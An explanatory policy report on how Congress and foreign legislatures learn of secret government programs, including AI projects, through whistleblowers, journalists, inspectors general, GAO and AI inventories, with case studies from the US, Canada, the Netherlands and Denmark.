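Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the administration was also considering much wider use of nondisclosure agreements for federal employees. Virginia Democrats introduced the bill in response. The Senate intelligence bill would address a different threat by requiring an agency to tell the intelligence committees whenever it asks the Justice Department to investigate a current or former intelligence employee for a crime. The committees could then at least notice if the employee had recently complained to them.

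### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, a CIA officer filed a complaint about a phone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The officer also wrote that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for highly sensitive intelligence. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, took the full 14 days allowed for his review. On August 26 he sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, as a credible urgent concern.

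Maguire had until September 2 to forward the complaint. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded on September 3 that it was not an urgent concern, because the President's call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. More than 60 inspectors general later objected that this conclusion overrode Atkinson's judgment and would discourage other whistleblowers.

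The committees learned of the complaint because Atkinson wrote to them on September 9 that it existed, though he did not describe it. Adam Schiff, chair of the House committee, subpoenaed the complaint and made the dispute public. The Washington Post then reported that the complaint concerned Trump's dealings with a foreign leader. The committees received it on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it and 23 days after the deadline. By then the House had begun an impeachment inquiry.

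Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later, Gabbard's office accused him of having "aggressively advanced" a false narrative (ODNI, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, 2026). Whatever Atkinson's motives, the White House's record of the call supported the complaint's main description of what Trump had asked for.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

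In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint accusing Gabbard of distributing classified information along political lines. The complaint also made a separate accusation about a general counsel's office. In June Tamara Johnson, then the inspector general, found that the first claim did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

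After Johnson's finding, the complainant still had the right to approach Congress, but needed security instructions from the Director, who was the subject of the complaint. The Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive notices, first saw the complaint on February 2, 2026. In a letter to Gabbard, Senator Mark Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant still had no instructions three weeks later. Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). According to the letter, Gabbard had explained that her acting general counsel never told her instructions were due.

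| | Ukraine complaint | Complaint about Gabbard |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | August 12, 2019 | May 2025 |
| Inspector general's finding | Credible | One claim not credible, the other impossible to assess |
| Reached members of Congress | September 25, 2019 | February 2, 2026 |
| Time taken | 44 days | More than eight months |
| First readers in Congress | The intelligence committees | The Gang of Eight, with redactions |

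Gabbard called the charge that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". She said she had never possessed it and first saw it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to advise on sharing it with Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. Christopher Fox, Johnson's successor, wrote that the intelligence behind the complaint was the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern complaint and that officials would ordinarily describe such material to the Gang of Eight only orally, KRDO reported. That sensitivity justifies careful handling but hardly explains the delay, because security instructions are meant to let employees report sensitive material safely.

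The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* credits a series of front-page articles with forcing the complaint's release. The timing makes that uncertain. The complainant's lawyer publicly accused Gabbard on February 2, the day the Gang of Eight got access, and Gabbard says she was already reviewing the complaint in January. Press inquiries or pressure from the lawyer may still have hurried her.

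The eight leaders could read a heavily redacted copy of the complaint but had to give it back. When members asked for the intelligence report it was based on, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. Warner and Himes called the refusal unprecedented. Although they had read the complaint, the two had to cite news reports alleging that the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law, and wrote that they could not confirm this.

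### David Grusch's hidden aircraft

Congress may be unable to tell whether a complaint is true, even when it is handled quickly. On July 26, 2023, David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House Oversight subcommittee under oath that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover crashed craft of nonhuman origin and copy their technology. Grusch had not seen the craft and relied on interviews he said he had conducted with more than 40 people over four years.

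Grusch had already gone to inspectors general. His former lawyers said the intelligence community's inspector general had found his claim that officials improperly concealed information from Congress "urgent and credible." The lawyers also said the complaint had not described the specifics of what he later claimed in public, though news coverage often treated the finding as support for the story about the craft. In the 14 days allowed for a decision, an inspector general can judge whether a complaint deserves attention but can't search every secret program in the government.

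At the hearing, Grusch repeatedly said he could give names and places only in a closed session. He was testifying to the Oversight Committee, which doesn't normally supervise special access programs, and its members had trouble arranging a closed session. The inspector general briefed some of them in January 2024, and they disagreed afterward about how much they had learned.

In March 2024 the Department of Defense office that investigates reports of unexplained objects published a review of government records going back to 1945. It found no evidence of a program like the one Grusch described. Some of the programs witnesses named did not exist, and others were real secret programs that had nothing to do with extraterrestrial technology. The investigators thought that a small group of people had been repeating the same claims to one another. They found one proposal, called Kona Blue, for a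 secret program to study recovered alien craft, but the Department of Homeland Security had rejected it, and it had never held any material.

This is strong evidence against Grusch's main claim, which was already very unlikely. It can't settle the question for anyone who believes officials also hid the program from the investigators, especially since the investigators worked for the Department he accused. Members had no independent way to check either account, because only a few committee leaders are allowed to hear about waived special access programs.

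An allegation about a secret AI project would be harder for legislators to dismiss than one about captured alien craft, because it would be far more plausible. They could investigate it more easily if the insider supplied details that someone else could check, such as a contractor, a site, a budget number or an exact phrase from a document, like the one Shane Harris used to trace part of Total Information Awareness. A secondhand account of what colleagues believe, however sincere, would help a committee much less.

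### Employees of AI companies

An AI company employee might learn about secret government work by joining the project with a clearance. Different rules apply to an employee who has no clearance but notices that the company has adapted a model for an unnamed customer.

Employees of intelligence agency contractors can use the urgent-concern procedure. For ordinary defense contracts, section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects employees who report gross mismanagement, waste, lawbreaking or a danger to public health or safety. The report can go to a member of Congress or an inspector general, among others. But the section excludes work for intelligence agencies, and protection from being fired doesn't permit anyone to give classified information to a person who isn't cleared to receive it.

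Congress has been trying to strengthen whistleblower protections for contractors. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act in May 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and the House passed its own version in July. The House bill would protect employees who refuse to break the law, stop companies from using nondisclosure agreements to waive whistleblower rights, and make clear that federal officials may not ask a contractor to punish a whistleblower. But the House bill doesn't cover contractors for the intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

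The two chambers must agree on one text before the bill can become law. House leaders scheduled a vote on an amended version of the Senate's bill for November 30, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). The House postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Such delays are common and don't mean that the bill lacks support.

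An employee without a clearance is usually bound only by the company's confidentiality agreement, but that can still be intimidating. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

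Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to fill that gap. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

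The proposal was not yet law in mid-September, when a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) listed whistleblower protections among the measures that still deserved Congress's attention. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the final defense bill will include Grassley's text.

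State law offers less protection. California protects warnings about AI safety only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Late changes to the bill also limited which employees it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Even Grassley's bill might not protect an employee who wants Congress to know that a secret AI project exists. The employee would have to reasonably believe that the project was dangerous or illegal. A well-run project that officials had hidden from most of Congress might be neither, and an employee with access to only part of it would have trouble judging whether it was.

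### How reporters confirm a classified program

Reporters often start with only a rumor or a code name, and seldom obtain a complete file on a classified program. They look for a second person who knows about the program independently, and compare what people tell them with contracts, job advertisements, court records and company announcements. Dana Priest and William Arkin of The Washington Post spent about two years matching public records with interviews for a 2010 series on secret government work, and identified 1,931 companies involved in it.

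Before publishing, reporters usually ask the agency for comment. Officials may correct an error or ask the editors to leave out a detail. A serious request to withhold a story suggests that much of it is true, but may also delay publication. The New York Times held its report on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for about a year after the Bush administration warned that publishing it would damage security.

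Sources who are right about a program overall can still get details wrong. USA Today's 2006 story about the NSA's phone-records program was broadly correct, but it named three phone companies as suppliers. Two of them denied having contracts to provide bulk records, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm what it had reported about them. Two anonymous sources who agree may have heard the story from the same colleague. Official documents, such as those Edward Snowden supplied, are usually better evidence.

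Once a newspaper has described a program, members who were briefed on it in secret can ask about it in public by citing the newspaper, though the information officially remains classified and they may not confirm it. Other members can ask why the committees kept quiet. The House, for example, voted on whether to cut off money for the phone-records program seven weeks after the first stories from Snowden's documents.

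Publicity doesn't always turn Congress against a program, as Project Maven's growing budget after the Google story showed.

### Leak prosecutions and searches

Government employees who give classified information to reporters can face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, and courts have not let them argue in their defense that the public needed to know. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who later worked for a contractor, gave The Intercept documents about US drone strikes. He pleaded guilty and in 2021 received 45 months in prison.

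Investigators can often identify a source without the reporter's help. When The Intercept showed officials a secret NSA report in 2017, the agency found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had used her work computer to e-mail The Intercept. If a program had very few cleared employees, investigators would have even fewer people to check.

Reporters have more protection than their sources. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government has never won a conviction against a conventional news reporter for publishing classified information. But the Court ruled a year later that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify before a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a law letting them refuse.

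The Justice Department has at times adopted policies limiting its own leak investigations. In 2021, Attorney General Merrick Garland largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in these cases. His successor, Pam Bondi, reversed that policy in April 2025, so prosecutors may again seek subpoenas and search warrants for reporters' records, with approval from senior officials.

On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a contractor accused of illegally keeping classified documents, and told her she was not a target. A judge temporarily stopped the government from examining the devices. Natanson had recently written that more than 1,000 current and former federal employees had contacted her, so the search could have exposed many sources who had nothing to do with the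 contractor.

### Reporters leave the Pentagon

In October 2025 the Department of Defense told reporters they had to accept new rules to keep their building passes. The rules allowed officials to treat reporters as security risks for seeking information the Department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly all major news organizations refused, and their reporters handed in their passes. The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge found much of the policy unconstitutional. The Department said it would appeal and introduced new rules requiring escorts for reporters inside the building.

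Reporters without passes lose chance conversations and easy access to officials who can explain a document or correct a mistake. Losing passes hasn't stopped them from getting important stories, though. News organizations revealed Claude's role in the raid on Venezuela and the false intelligence about a Chinese ship after their reporters had left the Pentagon, and DefenseScoop obtained the memo that made Maven a program of record. Sources for such stories would probably avoid talking in a Pentagon corridor anyway. The seizure of phones and computers is probably a greater danger to this kind of reporting, because it can identify the sources.

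### The government's case against leaks

Officials argue that leaks show adversaries how the United States watches them. A group that learns its calls are under surveillance can stop using phones. An army that learned which disguises fool Maven's software could use them on its vehicles. An employee who knows one part of a program may not realize that a harmless-looking detail would identify an informant, and the agency can't undo the disclosure.

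Some leaks have little to do with oversight. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group and in 2024 received 15 years in prison. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programs of interest to adversaries. The committee had overseen the NSA for years and so had its own record to defend, but its point about the range of documents is serious, because a person can expose a program that Congress should have stopped and also take files that the public has no need to see.

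Outsiders can seldom check the government's estimates of harm from disclosure, because the evidence is usually secret too. Some warnings have proved exaggerated. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication. The harm depends on what a reporter publishes. News that an agency uses a particular AI model would probably help an enemy much less than a list of the model's weaknesses.

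Leaks can also lead officials to tell Congress less. In June 2025, after reporters obtained an early assessment of US strikes on Iran, the White House said it would limit the classified information it shared with lawmakers, although nobody had publicly shown that the leak came from Congress.

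## What do inspectors general and auditors find?

Inspectors general and government auditors can legally read secret files and report on them to Congress. In most known cases, though, they examined programs that some legislators had already heard of. They are more useful for finding out how well a program works, which Congress seldom learns from budgets or notices. Their position has weakened since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Defense. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, has had only one member since about then.

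### Choosing a subject and getting access

The Department of Defense's inspector general may start any audit or investigation the office "considers appropriate", under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The idea can come from inside or outside the office. A complaint by Diane Roark and her colleagues led to the audit of the NSA's Trailblazer program, and Senator Charles Grassley asked for the audit of Total Information Awareness (TIA). A 2008 law required the joint review of NSA surveillance, while the inspector general's own staff decided to review Project Maven a second time. In all four cases, someone outside the program knew about it before the review began.

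Federal law entitles inspectors general to their agencies' records, but their staff need security clearances, and separate permission for special access programs. Officials don't always tell inspectors general that a program exists. The NSA's inspector general learned of the agency's warrantless surveillance in August 2002, ten months after it began. Four members of Congress had known about it since October 2001.

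Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, through the head of the agency. If they find a particularly serious or flagrant problem, they tell the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send their report to the committees within seven days. They also brief committees and publish individual reports, often with secrets removed. For certain contract audits, the U.S. Code requires them to give committees an unredacted annex. A committee may therefore know far more about an audit than someone who reads the public version.

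### When the Secretary can stop an audit

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General*, agency heads normally may not prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit. But the Secretary of Defense may do so when an audit requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary can stop the audit, block a subpoena or withhold the information after determining that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. An audit of how commanders use Maven to choose targets would almost certainly need some of this information.

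The inspector general then has 30 days to send a statement to several committees, including both Armed Services committees. The Secretary has another 30 days to send the reasons, so Congress might wait two months for an explanation. The statute sets no minimum level of detail for either document. But even a vague statement would alert the committees that the Secretary had stopped the inspector general from examining something, and members could start asking questions.

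The notice is less useful when a secretary simply never mentions a program to the inspector general, because the secretary hasn't prohibited anything and so owes Congress no notice.

The Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General have similar powers. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must send Congress a copy within 30 days. The CIA director may also stop an investigation to protect "vital national security interests", but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

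Public examples are rare. In January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno used her power to delay publication of an inspector general's report on allegations linking the CIA and Nicaraguan rebels to crack cocaine sales. The Justice Department released the report that July.

### Has an inspector general ever been first?

There is no clear public case of an inspector general telling Congress about a secret program that no member had heard of. The reports on TIA, Maven and the NSA's warrantless surveillance all came after those programs had become public.

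Congress has learned a great deal about programs' effects from inspectors general. Leaders of the intelligence committees first heard about the CIA's harsh interrogation methods in 2002. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general completed a report recording that interrogators had used waterboarding, or simulated drowning, 183 times on one prisoner. The full committees did not get the report until September 2006.

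The nearest example of a discovery involves the FBI. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge's approval. The auditors reported in March 2007 that the FBI had also sent telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", which no law authorized. These letters cited emergencies and usually promised that subpoenas would follow, but in many cases there was no emergency and agents had not asked for a subpoena. Most of Congress evidently learned of the practice from the audit, though legislators had directed the auditors to the right part of the FBI by choosing the subject.

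An inspector general might come across a secret AI project in the same way, during an unrelated check of a data center's construction costs or a company's invoices. The investigation that three senators requested in September 2026, after the false report about a Chinese ship, could also turn up AI systems the senators had not heard of.

### What GAO may examine

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The President can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from its chair. Senior Democrats who got no answer from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could therefore ask GAO to investigate, although its reviews often take a year or more.

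GAO regularly audits military programs, including classified ones, and can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records. But it can't sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department went further, advising that GAO had no right to information about intelligence activities, whose oversight Congress had left to the intelligence committees. GAO disagrees. By 1988 it had not actively audited the CIA for more than two decades, because the CIA had restricted GAO's access in the early 1960s.

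A 2010 law required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. Under the directive issued in 2011, agencies may not refuse GAO simply because the intelligence budget pays for a program. But they should generally withhold information when GAO is reviewing "core" intelligence work, which includes collection operations, analytical techniques and intelligence funding. Software that sorts intercepted messages would probably count as an analytical technique. GAO might still be able to review the construction of the data center that runs the software, since that might not count as core work.

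Congress has also failed to use the access GAO already had. In 2008 the Comptroller General, David Walker, told a Senate hearing that GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because nobody in Congress was asking for work there.

### Counting AI at the Department of Defense

Congress required the Department of Defense to produce its first inventory of AI projects in 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2022 report, broke down the 685 projects in the April 2021 inventory by military service. The Army had the most, with 232, followed by the Navy with 215, the Air Force with 80 and the Marine Corps with 33. Other defense organizations had about 125. Most of the 685 projects were still research. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects had procurement money, which pays for equipment that is ready to buy.

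The inventory left out classified projects and anything funded from operation and maintenance accounts. The Department could not yet track AI spending in that much detail, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). A similar inventory today could miss many unclassified subscriptions to frontier models because it would leave out operation and maintenance spending.

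GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a separate review of the Department's AI planning published that March, criticized how officials compiled the inventory. The officials said they would fix its limitations, including the lack of classified projects, in later phases. GAO found that they had no overall plan with requirements and deadlines for these fixes, and recommended that they write one. It is unclear whether the Department now has an inventory that includes its classified AI.

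GAO also found in December 2023 that the Department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, so Congress couldn't get a reliable count of the Department's AI specialists either.

### Errors in the civilian inventories

For another December 2023 report, GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the requirements in federal guidance. It left out the Department of Defense because it had recently reported on that department's AI. Twenty agencies listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses, and the other three said they had none.

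Only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as failing to state whether a system was in development or already in use. Two agencies listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, many of them about correcting the inventories. These were public lists of mostly ordinary software, and a secret list would have fewer readers to notice similar mistakes.

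GAO reported on the subject again in July 2025, using the inventories of 11 agencies. The number of AI uses they listed almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, grew from 32 to 282.

| Inventory | AI projects or uses | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, April 2021 | 685 | Classified projects and those paid for from operating funds |
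| 20 civilian agencies, reported in 2023 | About 1,200 | The Department of Defense; classified and sensitive uses |
| 11 civilian agencies, 2024 | 1,110 | All other agencies; classified and sensitive uses |

These totals don't measure how important AI is to an agency, because a tool that summarizes meetings and one that selects people for investigation each count as one use.

### Public lists and their exemptions

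An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020 required civilian agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Congress put the requirement into law two years later. Under rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, agencies must update their lists at least once a year and post a public version.

The rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from this duty. They also exclude AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that covers computer systems used for intelligence, weapons or the command of military forces. Civilian agencies may leave out uses that other laws or policies forbid them to disclose.

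The public lists can still add new information, even about programs the press has already found. In the summer of 2025, reporters revealed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on their phones. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's list named the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier.

A framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 directed national security agencies to list their "high-impact" AI uses every year, but not to publish the lists. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, and it is unclear whether another inventory requirement has replaced that one. If not, a cleared committee aide who asks for a list of the military's riskiest AI systems may find that nobody has kept one up to date.

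### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Of the cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general.

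A president may dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice. Law & Crime reports that Congress added a requirement for "detailed and case-specific reasons" in 2022 because Trump had cited little more than a loss of confidence when he fired inspectors general in his first term. The notice period gives committees time to ask a departing inspector general about unfinished investigations. Committees did not get that time in 2025, because agencies cut off the inspectors general from their offices and computers after the dismissal e-mails arrived.

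Eight of the 17 sued, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the President had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Even if they got their jobs back, the President could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She wrote that losing those 30 days in office was "not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

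Trump described the dismissals as a common practice. President Reagan set some precedent in 1981 when he dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired several. But Congress had not yet passed the 30-day rule or the requirement for detailed reasons. The administration also argued that inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and that the Constitution therefore bars Congress from restricting the President's power to remove them.

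Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. On June 29, 2026, the Court struck down a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from removal (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026).

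The ruling strengthens the administration's general position, but it may not settle the inspectors' case. The inspectors never claimed that the President needed good cause to dismiss them, only that he had to warn Congress and give his reasons. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the rest of the case, including any back pay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. It is unclear whether she has ruled.

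The dismissals have not stopped the Department of Defense's inspector general from criticizing its leaders. In December 2025 the office found that Hegseth had broken Department rules by sending details of a planned strike from his personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But that investigation began after a magazine had published the messages and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for a review. An inspector general who fears dismissal could choose not to audit a secret program, and Congress would have no way to notice.

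### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified counterterrorism programs and report on them to Congress and the public. In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed seven months earlier. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board had also begun to look at AI by July 2024, when it held a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism.

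The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. On January 21, 2025, the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their jobs. The removal of three Democrats left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. Trump had nominated two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in 2018. They sued, alleging that the administration wanted to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

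In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the board to take back members the President had dismissed. He wrote that letting the President dismiss members freely would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. An appeals court suspended his order on July 1 because the statute did not clearly limit the President's power to remove members.

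The White House argued that the Constitution lets the President "remove personnel who exercise his executive authority", according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports that the Justice Department also found it implausible that Congress had protected members from removal when it rewrote the board's statute in 2007. The statute's text supports the administration because it contains no explicit protection, so Walton had to infer one from the board's purpose and design.

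The *Slaughter* decision probably makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win. Their case was still before the appeals court on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for reinstating the protection. Four days later, a panel of the court considered the removal of members from two "obscure government boards", according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The privacy board was probably one of them.

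Williams and the staff continue to publish reports under a policy the board adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. In an April 2026 report, the staff largely praised Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They also suggested that FBI agents might be too rarely searching the collected messages for information about Americans. An advocate at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the report "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson answered that the staff's reports were professional and followed the board's own rules.

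The staff have also criticized how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. They concluded in a report that the process lacked rigor and had little effect on where the FBI sent its resources, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The staff can evidently still find fault with a known program, but Williams has no colleagues who could disagree with her or press for an investigation she would rather not start.

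## How do legislatures outside the United States find out?

Canada's national police described their use of spyware in June 2022 in response to a member of Parliament's written question to the government. Dutch legislators learned from a newspaper that an army unit was analyzing what citizens said online. In Denmark, a whistleblower took evidence to the board that oversees military intelligence. Germany and Britain have parliamentary committees that are allowed to see secret files, but these committees have still learned about important programs years late.

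### Canada: a question that named no program

On May 6, 2022, Tako van Popta, an opposition member of Canada's House of Commons, submitted a written question about government programs that collect information from Canadians' phones. Any member may submit such questions, and the government answers in a public document. Van Popta did not need to know that any particular program existed, because he asked for a list of every such program since January 2020. For each one, he wanted to know the purpose, the method, the responsible agency, the number of people tracked, and whether officials had consulted the Privacy Commissioner, who checks how the government handles personal data.

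The answer came less than seven weeks later. It described two Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) programs, according to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Device Investigative Tools Used by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police* (2022). Under one, a team secretly installed software on suspects' phones and computers, with a judge's approval. Such software can read encrypted messages and turn on a device's camera and microphone. The RCMP had set up the team in 2016, and another RCMP unit had done similar work before that.

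Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, found out only after the government had answered van Popta. The RCMP had begun drafting a privacy assessment in 2021 but had not shown it to him. His predecessor, Daniel Therrien, had followed the debate over police access to encrypted messages for years but was still surprised by how intrusive the tool was and how long the police had used it.

The committee held hearings that August and got better numbers. CTV News' *RCMP's use of spyware tools under scrutiny at parliamentary committee* reports that the RCMP first cited 10 uses, then told the committee it had targeted 49 devices in 32 investigations since 2017. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from counting different things. The RCMP refused to name its software, arguing that criminals would benefit. In November the committee recommended a list of banned spyware vendors and a legal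 duty to assess the effects on privacy before using high-risk tools, but it could not impose either.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body with access to classified files, may have learned of the spyware before Parliament did. It told the RCMP in September 2021 that it would review how the police handle encryption. The RCMP's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022) mention a technical briefing on the spyware for that review, but do not give its date. The agency suspended its review in July 2022, after a separate committee of parliamentarians with security clearances began a similar one.

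Journalists, not legislators, exposed the RCMP's use of facial recognition. In October 2019 the police began using software from Clearview AI, an American company that matches faces against billions of pictures copied from the internet. They admitted it in February 2020, after press reports about the company's customers. In June 2021 the Privacy Commissioner told Parliament that the RCMP had broken privacy law. Kelly (2022), who chaired the ethics committee during the spyware hearings, recalls that the committee also studied facial recognition, but the police had stopped using Clearview before that study.

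### The Netherlands: 87 reports and a newspaper

The Dutch army created the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) in March 2020, days after the coronavirus pandemic began. Its commanders wanted an overview of the crisis and a chance to practice using information as a military tool, which they had planned for years. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* describes LIMC as a data center for developing new algorithmic methods, such as trend analysis and sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of online posts. According to Security Management's *Leger beschuldigd van stiekem verzamelen van gegevens*, a Dutch summary of the newspaper's findings, the army fed large amounts of data into a computer system meant to automatically predict waves of infection or social unrest.

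LIMC was obscure rather than classified. It worked mostly from public sources and e-mailed its reports to as many as 94 addressees, including the police and several ministries. *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), the report of an official inquiry by the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, describes how the rest of the government found out. Army lawyers objected to the monitoring of social media in March 2020, but neither they nor the Defense Ministry's skeptical policy staff were on the mailing list. In July an Interior Ministry official passed one of the reports to a colleague at Defense, and the skeptics realized that the unit they were still arguing about had been operating for months.

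The newspaper NRC published its investigation on November 15, 2020, eight months after LIMC began. Twelve days later Ank Bijleveld, the defense minister, stopped the unit from collecting and analyzing information.

Members of the lower house sent written questions on November 24, and the ministry took until May 7, 2021 to answer them (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2021). Later that month the house passed a motion demanding an independent inquiry. The ministry sent an internal timeline instead, members repeated their demand, and a new minister appointed the inquiry in July 2022. Its report appeared more than two years after NRC's article.

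The inquiry concluded that the army had acted unlawfully for eight months because nobody had given it authority to do this work inside the country. But it found no sign that analysts had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them, which makes LIMC less sinister than NRC's headline about spying on the population suggested. The inquiry also found that officials had mentioned LIMC to Bijleveld in a briefing in late March 2020, though they told her too late that it had no legal basis. This corrected an impression one member had voiced in the Tweede Kamer, that she had learned of the operation only from the press.

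### Denmark: two verdicts on the same evidence

Since 2014, an independent Oversight Board has checked whether Denmark's intelligence services obey the law. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service, known as FE, must give the board the information it needs. On August 24, 2020, the board announced that, from its creation until that summer, FE had repeatedly withheld "key and crucial information" from it and had given it false information. The board learned this from material brought by one or more whistleblowers, not through its own inspections.

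A whistleblower employed by FE went first to the service's own managers, warning senior staff in 2015 that an intelligence agreement with the United States might be illegal (Roberts, 2020, *Spies likes us*). It is unclear whether the managers acted on the warning.

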